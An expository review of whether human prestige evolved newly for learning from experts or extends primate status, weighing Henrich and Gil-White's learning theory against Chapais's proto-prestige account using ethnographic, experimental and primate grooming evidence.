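# Whether human prestige is a new adaptation or an extension of primate status

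## What prestige and dominance are, and what it means for a trait to be new

Prestige is the standing that people freely give to someone they admire, most often for skill or knowledge. People ask a skilled hunter for advice and like to go out with him, although he can't make them do either. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), on which much later research builds, opens with a passage about such a hunter, whose acknowledged expertise draws a following of dependent people, though perhaps only for a time. Dominance is status that rests on force or intimidation. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes how an alpha male chimpanzee may get his way through charging displays and physical attacks. It also describes high-ranking female baboons, which can keep others away from the best feeding sites and have been seen to take in 30% more food than lower-ranking females.

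Researchers disagree about how the hunter's standing relates to the alpha male's. Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige evolved only in humans, as a way to reward experts for the chance to learn from them. The primatologist Bernard Chapais argues that monkeys and apes were already drawn to competent, high-ranking individuals, and that humans extended this attraction to many more kinds of skill. The answer matters to people who want to specify human social drives for an AI, especially for a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning algorithms and innate drives similar in design to the human brain's. If the drives behind prestige are old, these people could look for the circuits in monkeys, whose brains neuroscientists can study closely. Monkey brains may hold only part of what they need if the drives are new or if each person learns them.

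### Status, deference, dominance and prestige

Status is standing in a group that brings influence, attention or resources, however the individual gained it. Deference is yielding to, serving or praising another individual. Dominance and prestige are forms of status that differ in why others defer. Dominance rests on the ability to harm others, who defer out of fear. Prestige is status that others grant freely to someone they regard as skilled, knowledgeable or otherwise valuable. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence on whom people copy, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) describe deference to dominant individuals as coerced and deference to prestigious individuals as voluntary.

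Coerced deference seldom involves a fight. Subordinate monkeys and apes often give up food or keep their distance before any aggression takes place, as Vermande and Sterck (2020) point out in *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*. Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, explain this with the hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology. Two animals meet over food worth V, and the loser of any fight suffers harm C. If both are peaceable ("doves"), they split the food. If one is ready to fight (a "hawk") and the other is not, the hawk takes everything. Two evenly matched hawks fight, and each can expect (V − C)/2. When C is larger than V, that number is below zero, so an animal that meets a hawk does better to leave. Natural selection can then favour almost any rule that settles in advance which animal plays hawk and which plays dove, such as which is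 larger, which won their last fight, or which arrived first. A dominance hierarchy is a set of such settlements between pairs, in which the subordinate animal protects itself by yielding.

Chen Zeng and colleagues list fear and avoidance as the responses to a dominant individual, and admiration and approach as the responses to a prestigious one. Observers can therefore look for voluntary deference in animals that cannot report their feelings by recording whether lower-ranking animals approach an individual or avoid it. This is only a rough guide, because a monkey may sit beside a powerful groupmate in the hope of protection, or to appease her, rather than out of admiration for her skill.

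One person can have both forms of status. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, give the example of a schoolteacher whom some pupils obey because she controls punishments and others because they respect what she knows. In their laboratory study, strangers worked on a task in small groups and then rated one another. People rated high on either dominance or prestige had more influence over the outcome, though members liked the prestigious people and did not much like the dominant ones. In a second study, an eye tracker showed that viewers of video clips from these groups looked longer at dominant people and at prestigious people than at those low on both. The result is good evidence that adults today can gain status by either route, but it has no bearing on how old either route is.

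Vermande and Sterck found no agreed set of terms for social inequality, within or across disciplines. Many sociologists use "status" to mean only respect and admiration, according to a comparison of definitions by Cheng and colleagues. In personality psychology, "dominance" means an assertive temperament. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience*, an overview of animal research, includes a description of dominance as a personality trait that has prestige as one of its parts. So "prestige" in a paper on apes may not mean freely granted status.

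Some definitions also settle the dispute in advance. Lee and Yamamoto (2023), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, discuss the female primate in oestrus, who has a fertilisable egg that males want and cannot take by force. Primatologists call this kind of power leverage. Lee and Yamamoto do not count it as prestige, because they define prestige as having evolved from the capacity for social learning, and nobody is learning from her. There are good reasons to distinguish leverage from prestige. But if prestige involves learning by definition, no observation could show that it began as something given in return for other benefits, such as protection or meat. On the wider definition, people may value someone for any reason, so how prestige began remains a question for evidence.

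### Granting prestige and wanting it

Prestige depends on different psychological dispositions in those who grant it and those who want it. The conferring side consists of dispositions to notice skilled individuals, approach them, copy them and defer to them. The seeking side consists of dispositions to earn admiration, display what earns it and enjoy getting it.

Much of the theory is about the people who confer prestige. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, define prestige entirely from this side, as a tendency to confer status and influence freely on skilled or esteemed individuals. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, describes both sides. Admirers seek the prestigious person's company and pick up his beliefs, sometimes on matters outside his expertise.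 The prestigious person tends to be generous and humble, probably because sharing what he has advertises his abilities. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* addresses people who seek prestige more directly, treating prestige as a strategy of demonstrating expertise to win respect.

The disposition to confer prestige and the desire to have it could easily have different histories. A young hunter who attaches himself to the best tracker in camp gains from doing so even if the tracker does not care about being admired, so the disposition to confer prestige could spread without any desire for it. A desire to be admired for skill is less likely to have spread first, since it is useful only where others already reward skill. But that desire may not have needed to evolve separately. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of research on the two, mentions that psychologists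 have likened the desire for high rank to other fundamental motives such as the need to belong. If people want high rank regardless of how they get it, an old primate desire for rank could have led them to seek prestige as soon as skill became a way to rise. In that case, only the disposition to confer prestige would be new.

Experiments, too, tend to examine only one side of the relationship. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010) let chimpanzees watch two groupmates solve the same foraging problem in different ways. The watchers mostly copied the older, higher-ranking animal, who also had a record of success. Because one individual had all three traits, the experiment can't separate the effects of age, rank and past success. The result concerns whom chimpanzees copy, and doesn't show whether the model liked being watched or would have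 worked to keep an audience.

### Homology, convergence and co-option

Biologists have three terms for how a trait in one species can relate to a trait in another, or to its own past. Homology is likeness due to inheritance from a common ancestor. The human arm and the front leg of a horse are homologous because both descend from the forelimb of an early four-limbed animal, though they do different jobs. Convergence is likeness that evolved separately under similar pressures, as in the wings of insects and birds. Co-option is the use of an existing trait for a new function. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped some of them fly. Selection then went on reshaping them for flight.

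The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor did not fly. Whether a bat's wing is "the same thing" as a bird's therefore depends on the level of description, and the same difficulty arises in comparing human prestige with primate status.

### Three questions in one

"Is prestige new?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the behaviour exists in other primates, with monkeys or apes seeking out, copying and deferring to skilled individuals without being threatened. The second is whether humans inherited the mechanism, so that the brain systems and emotions involved in human admiration descend from ones our ancestors shared with other primates. The third is which selection pressure shaped the trait, meaning how individuals benefited from deferring.

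The answers can differ for a behaviour and the mechanism behind it. Suppose that monkeys start to groom a female after she learns to open a food box. Then at least part of the behaviour exists outside humans. But the monkeys may simply have learned that food turns up near her, and if human admiration works in some other way, only the behaviour is similar. Now suppose that no other primate courts experts at all, but that human pleasure in an admired person's company depends on the same circuits that draw a monkey's gaze to a high-ranking groupmate. Then the behaviour is new but the mechanism is old, just as feathers evolved before flight.

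The selection pressure is a separate question. Morgan and colleagues conclude from computer simulations and an online experiment that people's sensitivity to how much deference others receive is probably an evolved adaptation. This claim about what selection favoured could be true whether selection built the sensitivity from nothing or adjusted something that monkeys also have. They also write that it remains unclear whether human hierarchies are homologous with animal dominance. All three questions apply both to conferring prestige and to seeking it, so a full account of prestige would contain six answers, and most published arguments address one or two of them.

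### Cumulative culture

The selection pressure that Henrich and Gil-White propose depends on cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. For example, someone improves an arrow, others copy it accurately enough that the improvement outlives its inventor, and a later maker adds poison to the tip. If each learner lost as much as the last one added, nothing would accumulate. *The Big Man Mechanism*, a paper on prestige and cooperation, presents humans as a species entirely dependent on techniques, skills, norms and languages learned from others. This knowledge is unevenly spread, so some people are far better worth learning from than others. Chen Zeng and colleagues note that it is also what economists call a non-rival good. A hunter who teaches a boy to track still knows how to track, whereas a hunter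 who gives away meat has less meat. An expert can therefore teach many followers while giving up little. Whether this made people deferential is a separate question.

### Reasoning from living species to an ancestor

Behaviour leaves few fossils, so claims about how human ancestors behaved depend mostly on comparing living species. The closest living relatives of humans are chimpanzees and bonobos, which are more closely related to each other than either is to humans. The basic method is to prefer the history that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. If humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all have a trait, one origin in their common ancestor can explain it, whereas separate evolution would require at least two. The inference grows stronger with each additional branch of the family tree that has the trait.

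Counting gains and losses can rarely show that humans inherited a trait from a common ancestor when only one other species shares it. Suppose humans and chimpanzees have a trait that bonobos and the other apes lack. Either the common ancestor had it and bonobos lost it, or humans and chimpanzees evolved it independently. Both histories require two changes, so the count cannot distinguish them. If humans share a trait with one macaque species but no other ape, the count strongly favours independent evolution, because common descent would require a loss in every ape lineage that lacks the trait. The method also assumes that gains and losses are about equally likely, which is doubtful for behaviour because intelligent animals can learn similar habits in similar circumstances.

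Dominance clearly passes this test. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* cites the finding that dominance traits occur in virtually all primate species. Chen Zeng and colleagues report that chimpanzees and bonobos both form hierarchies and acknowledge rank with signals such as the pant-grunt. They also note that human infants of six to ten months expect larger and stronger individuals to prevail. They infer that humans probably inherited some form of dominance psychology from ancestors shared with both apes. This inference is a good one because several kinds of evidence from many species support it.

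There is much less evidence about prestige in animals, and many of the gaps don't show that it is absent. Lee and Yamamoto observe that most researchers who study animal hierarchies have looked only at dominance, assuming that prestige is unique to humans. They propose looking for animals that others approach more, do services for, copy, and follow in group decisions, as people do with prestigious individuals. They also expect chimpanzees and bonobos to differ. Chimpanzees have a steep, male-dominated hierarchy with frequent aggression, while bonobo society centres on females and is more tolerant, so neither species can serve as a model for the common ancestor. Even a clear negative result would need careful interpretation. Wild chimpanzees use tools more often and more skilfully than wild bonobos, yet the two do equally well in captivity, so someone who had watched only wild bonobos would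 have underestimated their ability. Researchers could similarly miss prestige by watching a group in which no animal knows anything the others need.

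## The case that prestige is a new adaptation for learning from experts

Someone who can learn by watching others still has to decide whom to watch. If the arrow-makers in a camp differ in skill, a learner who copies one at random will end up about average, and one who copies the best will do better. Henrich and Gil-White argue that, because of this advantage, natural selection favoured people who could rank their possible models (the individuals they might copy) and choose the most successful. They also argue that voluntary deference grew out of the competition for those models.

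### How learning leads to deference

A learner must do more than choose an expert to copy, because much of a skill is hard to see from a distance. If she spends time beside the expert, she sees more attempts and sees them more clearly, and the expert may correct her mistakes. She therefore copies the skill more accurately and completely.

Prestige also helps with another problem, which is that learners often can't tell which of an expert's habits bring him success. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) gives the example of a girl who hopes to be a great hunter and watches the best one in her community. He sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, prays briefly before shooting, blackens his face with charcoal and fixes a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might help, so she copies most or all of them. If she copied only what she understood, she would miss useful techniques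 along with useless ones, since even the experts don't know why many of their inherited methods work. The paper calls this copying in "bundles", and a learner needs long exposure to an expert to pick up a whole bundle.

Several learners will want the same expert, and they can't all be close to him at once. He can also refuse them, for example by going hunting with somebody else, and nobody can take his knowledge by force as they might take his meat. Learners therefore compete to make themselves welcome. They help with his projects, give way to him in conversation, praise him in public and bring him gifts. Henrich and Gil-White propose that selection favoured people inclined to behave like this, because they got closer to the best experts and stayed there longer.

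On this account, learners defer to experts in exchange for close contact that lets them learn. Let E be the value of what the expert knows beyond what the learner could work out or pick up without deferring, f the share of E that she can acquire through close contact, and d the value of what she gives up by deferring. Deferring is worthwhile when f × E is greater than d. She can therefore give up more when the expert knows more or when she is better at copying, but deferring isn't worthwhile if either E or f is close to zero.

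Once many people defer to experts, a newcomer can use that deference to decide whom to learn from. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that when large game is widely scattered, a hunter's returns depend partly on luck, so a few days' observation reveals little about his skill. But his neighbours have watched him for years, and the newcomer can see whom they listen to, imitate and defer to. By learning first from the people who receive the most deference, the newcomer benefits from those years of observation. Henrich and Gil-White treat this prestige-biased learning as a later adaptation that could evolve only after deference to experts had become common.

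Choosing a successful model may well be older than humans, since the chimpanzees that Horner and colleagues tested also copied one groupmate more than another. The case for a human novelty rests mainly on deferring to models in exchange for access to them, and on using other people's deference as a guide to whom to copy. Both are behaviors of the people who confer prestige, and the theory leaves open whether the desire for admiration is also new.

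### What the theory predicts

If deference buys a chance to learn, people should treat an expert differently from someone who can hurt them. The two kinds of status lead to these expectations:

| | Deference to an expert | Deference to a dominant individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaze** | People watch closely in order to learn | People may watch closely too, in order to see trouble coming |
| **Proximity** | People approach and linger | People keep their distance |
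| **Gifts and help** | People offer them unasked | People give things up under threat |
| **Imitation** | People copy him, even outside his field | People comply, with no particular reason to copy |
| **Age** | Standing rises as knowledge builds up | Standing falls as strength declines, unless allies make up for it |
| **Fear** | Little or none | Fear is the reason for yielding |

The predictions for dominance are clearly the opposite of those for prestige on proximity and fear, and they are also opposite on age among people past their physical prime. Gaze is a poor way to tell the two apart, because viewers in the eye-tracking study by Cheng and colleagues looked more at both dominant and prestigious people. Gifts help distinguish prestige from dominance only if an observer can tell that the giver was free to refuse.

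Gaze can't distinguish prestige from dominance, but it can show whether learners use other people's attention to choose whom to copy. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested this with children, using models who differed only in how much bystanders looked at them. *The Big Man Mechanism* reports that children who had seen bystanders watch a model use one object were 13 times as likely to copy how that model used a different object, and four times as likely to copy the model's choice of food or drink. The children had seen no evidence that the model was more skilled, and they had nothing to fear. However, the study did not test whether they would have given something up to be near the model.

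The evidence that people defer to experts in return for the chance to learn from them is mostly ethnographic. *The Big Man Mechanism* quotes the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islanders, among whom younger men attached themselves to a skilled and generous man, gave him whatever presents they could, helped him cut canoes and joined his turtle hunts. In the Kalahari, good hunters have more say in discussions even though their bands work hard to stop anyone from rising too far. People there insult a hunter's kill to curb his pride, and credit the animal to the owner of the arrowhead instead of the man who shot it. They are unlikely to defer out of fear to a man they all feel free to mock. But the man in the Andaman example was generous and good-tempered as well as skilled, so the younger men may have wanted a share of the turtle as much as they wanted to learn how to hunt.

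People who copy experts' behavior in bundles will also imitate them outside their field. Fijian villagers, for example, are more willing to learn about fishing from people they consider good at growing yams. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd also mention the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in the *New York Times* about having a double mastectomy after a genetic test. Thousands of women in five countries then sought genetic screening, and the surge lasted more than six months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article told readers that such a test existed and what it could reveal. That information would have been useful from anybody, though Jolie's fame certainly helped it spread. Jiménez and Mesoudi also find an inconsistency in the original theory, in which Henrich and Gil-White treat prestige as belonging to a particular field but also expect prestigious people to have influence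 beyond it.

The prediction about age has had mixed results. Jiménez and Mesoudi review two studies of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In one, Reyes-García and colleagues asked villagers to name important men, and found no link between prestige and either age or knowledge of medicinal plants. But most nominations went to men in formal positions, and Jiménez and Mesoudi object that asking about importance confuses power with prestige. In the other, von Rueden and colleagues found that good hunters received much more respect, and that respect rose with age and then fell. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues found that hunting reputation also rose and then fell with age among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza men with better reputations shot more accurately, could draw stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, but didn't have sharper eyesight.

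If people admire current skill, and skill declines in old age, then prestige that rises and later falls with age fits the theory better than prestige that rises steadily. But among the Tsimane, success in physical confrontations followed a similar curve, so age does little to distinguish prestige from dominance there. It might do more in a society where old people lose their strength but keep their knowledge.

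When members of university sports teams rated one another, their ratings for dominance and prestige were almost unrelated. The prestigious players tended to be kind and even-tempered, and teammates asked them for advice on many subjects. If prestige were the same thing as dominance, the two ratings should have risen together. These results support a distinction between two kinds of status in people today, but they can't show that learning was the original benefit of deference, because people might also be fond of a kind and able teammate for other reasons.

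### Why Henrich and Gil-White confine prestige to humans

As Jiménez and Mesoudi explain, Henrich and Gil-White assume that prestige could evolve only in a species whose members copy one another accurately, which humans arguably do far better than any other animal. Cheng and colleagues give the same reason for calling prestige "likely unique to humans". Only this assumption excludes other primates, because the bargain between learner and expert does not itself involve language or any other uniquely human trait.

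In the inequality, f is very small for an ape that sits beside an expert but takes away only a vague idea of what to do, so a place beside the expert isn't worth much grooming or food. Poor copying also keeps E small over the generations, because improvements disappear with their inventors and the best animal in the group never knows much more than an ordinary one could discover alone.

Copying varies in accuracy, though. In local enhancement, one animal's activity draws another's attention to a place or object, and the second animal works out what to do by itself. A chimpanzee can learn of a nut-cracking site from its groupmates this way without a close view of the best nutcracker. In more faithful forms of learning, the animal picks up the action by watching it. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* (2026) says these forms probably lie on a continuum, with learning by direct observation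 or interaction at the high-fidelity end. The premise is therefore incomplete without a statement of how accurate copying must be before access to experts is worth deferring to them, and no one has measured that threshold.

### What recent work on chimpanzees does to the premise

One test is whether chimpanzees can learn from others what they can't easily discover for themselves. If they can't, an expert has little to offer them. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave chimpanzees a task that they had failed to solve independently. The researchers then taught the solution to some chimpanzees, and others acquired it through social learning. The experiment tested only one skill, and it doesn't show that the learners needed anyone's permission to watch or offered anything in return.

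A second group, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, looked for signs that chimpanzee culture accumulates. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), they compared where chimpanzees use simple and complex toolsets with genetic traces of past movement between populations. Where one site had a complex toolset and another had its simpler components, the genes indicated that migrating females had once connected the two. According to a summary by the University of Zurich, the pattern suggests that chimpanzees built the complex toolsets by adding to the simple ones or modifying them, which is cumulative culture by the usual definition. However, this evidence comes from geography and ancestry, not from direct observation of toolsets becoming more complex.

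*Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* presents evidence from later fieldwork that wild chimpanzees learn a broad range of behaviour by observation. Earlier studies mostly examined particular habits, such as cracking nuts or soaking up water with moss. Together, these studies make it hard to argue that apes copy too poorly to benefit from a skilled groupmate.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that it requires enough culture to make access to experts worth the effort repeatedly over a lifetime, so other primates can have some culture without contradicting it. Gunasekaram and colleagues themselves find only "a few instances" of cumulative culture in chimpanzees and ask why it stayed at such an early stage. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) summarises the main differences between humans and other primates as ones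 of mechanism and scale. Humans imitate more faithfully, and they experiment, invent and spread inventions more often and faster. A child in a foraging band has dozens of difficult skills to learn, whereas a young chimpanzee may have a handful, and it learns what it can from its mother's example without having to win anyone's favour.

If this reply is right, the theory could still be true, but researchers would have to check species by species whether prestige is unique to humans, because they could no longer deduce it from poor copying in apes. If apes couldn't copy, it would follow almost directly that other primates lack prestige. If they copy moderately well and have a little cumulative culture, we should expect them to have a little prestige too, perhaps limited to a few valuable skills. Gunasekaram and colleagues trace the origins of cumulative culture to the common ancestor of humans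 and chimpanzees, so some pressure to court experts could have existed before the two lineages separated. Lee and Yamamoto make a similar prediction for living apes: because wild chimpanzees depend more on tools than bonobos do, a new tool skill should raise a chimpanzee's standing more than a bonobo's.

### How copied leaders might spread cooperation

Henrich, Chudek and Boyd later asked what else would happen in a species that copies its prestigious members. Prestigious people in small societies often lead hunts, raids and building work, and their followers help even when they could leave the work to others. Their paper *The Big Man Mechanism*, named after the self-made leaders of Melanesia, contains a mathematical model in which imitation alone can produce this cooperation. The model leaves out punishment, reputation, kinship and repeated dealings between the same people to isolate the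 effect of imitation.

In the model, people form teams of n members, each with one high-status leader. A member who contributes gives up c and produces a benefit b, which the whole team shares equally, so the contributor gets back only b/n. When b/n is less than c, anyone does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader's choice with probability p, and otherwise does what they learned in childhood. Children in the next generation are more likely to copy adults who did well.

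Cooperation can spread because copying a leader makes members of a team more alike and teams more different from one another. Many followers of a cooperative leader contribute and benefit from one another's work, while many followers of a selfish leader hold back and have little to share. Contributors are therefore grouped together more often than they would be by chance. If each follower copies the leader with probability p, two followers have both copied with probability p². In a large team, cooperation spreads when p²b is greater than c, where b is the benefit of a contribution and c is what the contributor gives up. The benefit has to be more than four times what the contributor gives up if followers copy half the time, but a little over twice as much is enough if they copy 70% of the time.

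Cooperation spreads more easily in small teams, because the leader's own contribution is a larger part of the total and each contributor gets back more of the benefit. When followers copy the leader less than about 40% of the time, increasing the team from five people to 20 greatly narrows the conditions under which cooperation spreads. When they copy more than 80% of the time, team size makes little difference.

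Group size matters more for the genetic part of the model. Genes that make leaders generous can spread because a generous leader sets an example and then takes a share of what the followers produce. But such genes may sometimes make followers generous too, and those followers lose out without inspiring anybody. This is a small drawback in a team of five, but in a team of 100, even a 20% chance that the gene affects a follower makes it much harder for the gene to spread. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd therefore expect natural selection to have made prestigious leaders especially generous in small groups, but not in large ones.

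They also separate copying from obedience. If followers go along with the leader at the time, out of fear or politeness, but later return to their old habits, cooperation can't spread in large groups. They suggest this may be why high-ranking monkeys and apes generate so little cooperation, since primate studies show little lasting prestige-biased learning.

One experiment fits part of this account. After a trivia quiz, some players received gold stars, ribbons and applause, supposedly for doing well but in fact at random. Pairs then played a game in which one person chose first whether to cooperate and the other responded. Players without stars copied a starred first mover 45% of the time, while starred players copied an unstarred first mover 30% of the time. Starred players cooperated in 55% of games when they went first, against 33% for unstarred first movers, but in only 13% when they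 went second. So the award made people more cooperative when they had someone to lead, not in general. Adults could have learned from experience that others follow the successful, so the result doesn't settle whether selection shaped the tendency.

The model also can't show where prestige came from, because it assumes that followers copy high-status people. It does add a possible consequence of prestige, and a reason why selection might have kept changing prestigious people after prestige appeared.

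### What would count against the theory

The most direct evidence against this account would be deference to skill from which nobody can learn. Lee and Yamamoto propose an experiment that could reveal it in apes. Researchers would teach a few animals to open a puzzle box for food, let them perform in front of the group, and record whether others groomed them more and stayed closer. Onlookers could learn the technique by watching in some versions of the box but not in others, and a further version would also release food to animals nearby. If groupmates courted a performer just as much when they couldn't learn the technique, the chance to learn could not explain their interest. If their interest rose only when they got food, the food would be the simplest explanation.

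In people, a single example of deference to someone the admirer can't learn from would be weaker evidence against the learning theory. Football fans admire strikers they will never meet or play like, but a defender of the theory can reply that this inclination evolved in small bands and now also operates where it brings no benefit. That reply is plausible, but it could explain away almost any counterexample. A fairer test would compare skills that are equally valuable to the group but differ in how much an admirer could learn, and see whether deference differs too.

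The theory's defenders have also broadened what they accept as a source of prestige. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng and colleagues attribute prestige to information "or other non-rival goods", and Henrich, Chudek and Boyd accept that a person can gain forms of prestige from things like a large network of friends and allies. These concessions are sensible, but each accommodates an observation that would have counted against the original theory. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd still maintain that only learning can explain why young children copy the people whom others watch, and why people ask skilled athletes for advice on unrelated subjects. The strongest challenge would be a rival theory that explained both without learning.

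Evidence from other species could separately test whether prestige evolved for learning from experts and whether only humans have it. If monkeys with few traditions freely deferred to their most skilled members, as Chapais believes they do in a limited form, cultural learning would not be necessary for such deference to evolve. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd allow that elephants, whales and dolphins may have enough cultural transmission for prestige to affect cooperation as it does in the model. If these animals courted their experts, prestige would not be uniquely human, but the proposed link between prestige and culture would have more support.

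## The case that prestige extends status already found in other primates

Chapais argued in 2015 that high-ranking monkeys and apes attract groupmates as well as frighten them, because they are good at things their groupmates need. He calls this attraction proto-prestige and thinks it existed before culture began to accumulate. He was replying to Henrich and Gil-White, who hold that other primates yield to high-ranking groupmates out of fear, so human admiration for experts needs a separate origin.

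### Chapais's argument

Chapais begins with the claim that dominance is itself a kind of competence. To keep a high rank, a monkey has to win fights or recruit allies, and both take ability. Other monkeys value that ability, so a dominant animal also earns some prestige, and no animal's status comes from coercion alone. Chapais thinks competence, including skill at fighting, is the only way to reach high status, whereas *Two Ways to the Top*, by Cheng and colleagues, describes two.

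He then divides primate dominance into a competitive and a cooperative part. In the competitive part, a high-ranking animal takes what it wants by force or threat. In the cooperative part, lower-ranking animals seek its help. For example, a female who is losing a quarrel over fruit needs a helper whom her opponent won't challenge, and the highest-ranking female in the group is the best one she could have. She therefore has a reason to approach the powerful animal despite also having a reason to avoid her. Proto-prestige is this attraction to the powerful animal.

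The losing female can't force a powerful groupmate to take her side, just as an apprentice can't force a master to teach him. Each needs help from someone who is free to refuse, so each has to be agreeable. Chapais concludes that competence gives the same general type of power in humans as in other primates, because in both the power comes from others' dependence.

From this likeness he infers homology, meaning that humans inherited their admiration for experts from their primate ancestors' attraction to high rank. The last step is co-option, in which people began to respond with the old attraction to the many new skills that accumulating culture made possible. As Vermande and Sterck summarise the resulting difference, a monkey's admired abilities come from its coercive rank or go along with it, whereas people can also excel at making tools, dancing or dealing with the supernatural, even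 if they are unable to hurt anybody.

Both theories depend on cumulative culture but give it different roles. Henrich and Gil-White argue that it gave people their reason to defer to the skilled, while Chapais argues that the inclination already existed and culture multiplied the skills that could trigger it. He therefore expects monkeys to seek out skilled groupmates even when there is almost nothing to learn from them.

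Other researchers had traced prestige to primate rank before Chapais. In 1975, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argued that natural selection had turned the general primate striving for rank into a human need for self-esteem, which people satisfy by seeking prestige in whatever their culture values. Barkow mainly explained why people want prestige, while Chapais's homology mainly concerns why others grant it, so the two accounts are compatible but need separate evidence.

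### Who grooms whom

Much of the evidence for proto-prestige comes from grooming, in which one monkey cleans another's fur. Grooming takes time, and Vermande and Sterck note that primates can seldom force others to groom them, because a partner can refuse. If lower-ranking animals groom higher-ranking ones more than they are groomed in return, they seem to do it by choice.

Research on this question has followed a model that the primatologist Robert Seyfarth published in 1977, which Tiddi, Aureli and Schino (2012) explain in *Grooming Up the Hierarchy*. Seyfarth assumed that female monkeys groom in return for benefits, such as help in fights or tolerance at a feeding site, and that high-ranking females have the most to offer. Every female would therefore like to groom the highest-ranking females, but time for grooming is limited and higher-ranking females push lower-ranking ones aside. Those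 pushed aside settle for partners closer to their own rank. The model therefore predicts that grooming will go up the hierarchy and that most of it will take place between females of similar rank.

The general tendency of primates to groom higher-ranking animals is well established. In *Grooming, competition and social rank among female primates*, Schino (2001) combined published data on 27 groups from 14 species and found that attraction to high-ranking animals played a significant part in who groomed whom, along with attraction to kin and competition for partners. The evidence is most consistent for Old World monkeys, such as macaques and baboons. In *Whom to Groom and for What?*, Roubová, Konečná and colleagues (2015) found that grooming went up the hierarchy among 17 female Barbary macaques, though friendship and kinship also mattered. Results for American capuchins have been less consistent,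 and in two species earlier researchers found the opposite of what Seyfarth predicted.

It is less clear what groomers get in return. *Grooming and agonistic support* (Schino, 2007) combined 36 studies to test whether primates side with those who groom them. According to Tiddi and colleagues, the correlation was weak but highly significant, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but whom a monkey grooms poorly predicts who will help it in a fight. Results also differ between species. *Grooming and coalitions in Japanese macaques* (Schino, Polizzi di Sorrentino and Tiddi, 2007) found that the macaques exchanged grooming for support, while other researchers found no such exchange in chacma baboons. Primates return grooming for grooming more reliably. *Grooming reciprocation among female primates* (Schino and Aureli, 2007) found a correlation of 0.58 between grooming given and grooming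 received, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

Tiddi and colleagues tested Seyfarth's full model on nine wild female capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, over ten months. A female gave about 0.48 more grooming episodes for each step up in her partner's rank (p = 0.008) and about 0.39 fewer for each step of distance between their ranks (p = 0.034). These effects nearly cancel out for partners above her, so on these figures she groomed the top female only slightly more than the one just above herself. The effects add up for partners below her, so grooming fell by almost one episode for each step down. Kinship also had a strong effect, with a mother or daughter receiving about one extra episode.

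The researchers then looked for three possible benefits to the groomers. High-ranking females more often fed within three metres of the subordinates that groomed them most (coefficient 0.02, p = 0.003). They did not support those subordinates more often in fights (−0.0002, p = 0.91) or attack them less (−0.012, p = 0.88). Tiddi and colleagues suggest that these females may get support from the alpha male and so do not need to groom one another for it.

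The feeding result is only a correlation from one small group. The analysis controlled for kinship but not for how much time two females spent together. Two females who liked each other's company might groom more and also feed side by side, even if neither act was done in return for the other.

### Attraction, appeasement or payment

A monkey may groom a powerful groupmate because it is drawn to her abilities, to avoid being attacked, or in exchange for a place at a fruit tree. Chapais's argument depends on the first explanation being at least partly true, but the direction of grooming is consistent with all three.

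If grooming were appeasement, it should increase after threats and make further attacks less likely. Among the capuchins, dominant females attacked the subordinates that groomed them most just as often as the others. Grooming might still calm a partner for a few minutes without affecting the number of attacks over ten months. But appeasement is also hard to reconcile with the finding that high-ranking females groomed more (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), since low-ranking females presumably had the most to fear. High-ranking females also matched their grooming more closely to their partners' rank. Seyfarth's model explains both results, because in it females compete to groom the top animals and the low-ranking ones lose.

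There is better evidence that primates groom in exchange for benefits. Female golden snub-nosed monkeys groom mothers, apparently in return for being allowed to handle their infants, and *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* reports that they groom for longer when infants are scarce. They need not admire the mother to do this. Grooming also doesn't always go to the animal with higher standing. *By Reverence, Not Fear* mentions male chimpanzees that groom others over time and receive their support in fights for rank. These males are seeking rank themselves and groom others to win their support.

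Differences between species also support the view that monkeys groom high-ranking animals in exchange for benefits. Vermande and Sterck report that grooming goes to higher-ranking animals in species with despotic hierarchies but has no relation to rank in egalitarian ones. If monkeys groomed able groupmates out of admiration, they should do so at least as freely in egalitarian species, where it is safer to approach them. Chapais could reply that high-ranking animals have less to offer in an egalitarian group. That may well be true, but the attraction then depends on what the animal can give, and exchange explains that without admiration.

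The alternatives overlap, however, because natural selection can lead animals to enjoy what benefits them. A monkey might like being near high-ranking animals because her ancestors who liked it got more food, without having to calculate the benefits of a powerful friend. She would feel attraction, and the benefit would explain why that attraction evolved. Chapais's cooperative part of dominance involves benefits of this kind. A useful test would therefore be whether the attraction continues when the benefit stops.

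The clearest evidence would be animals watching, staying near and grooming a skilled groupmate that is low-ranking, harmless and unable to give them anything, because neither fear nor reward could easily explain their behavior. Experiments that train one animal to open a food box come close to this, although the others often get some of the food.

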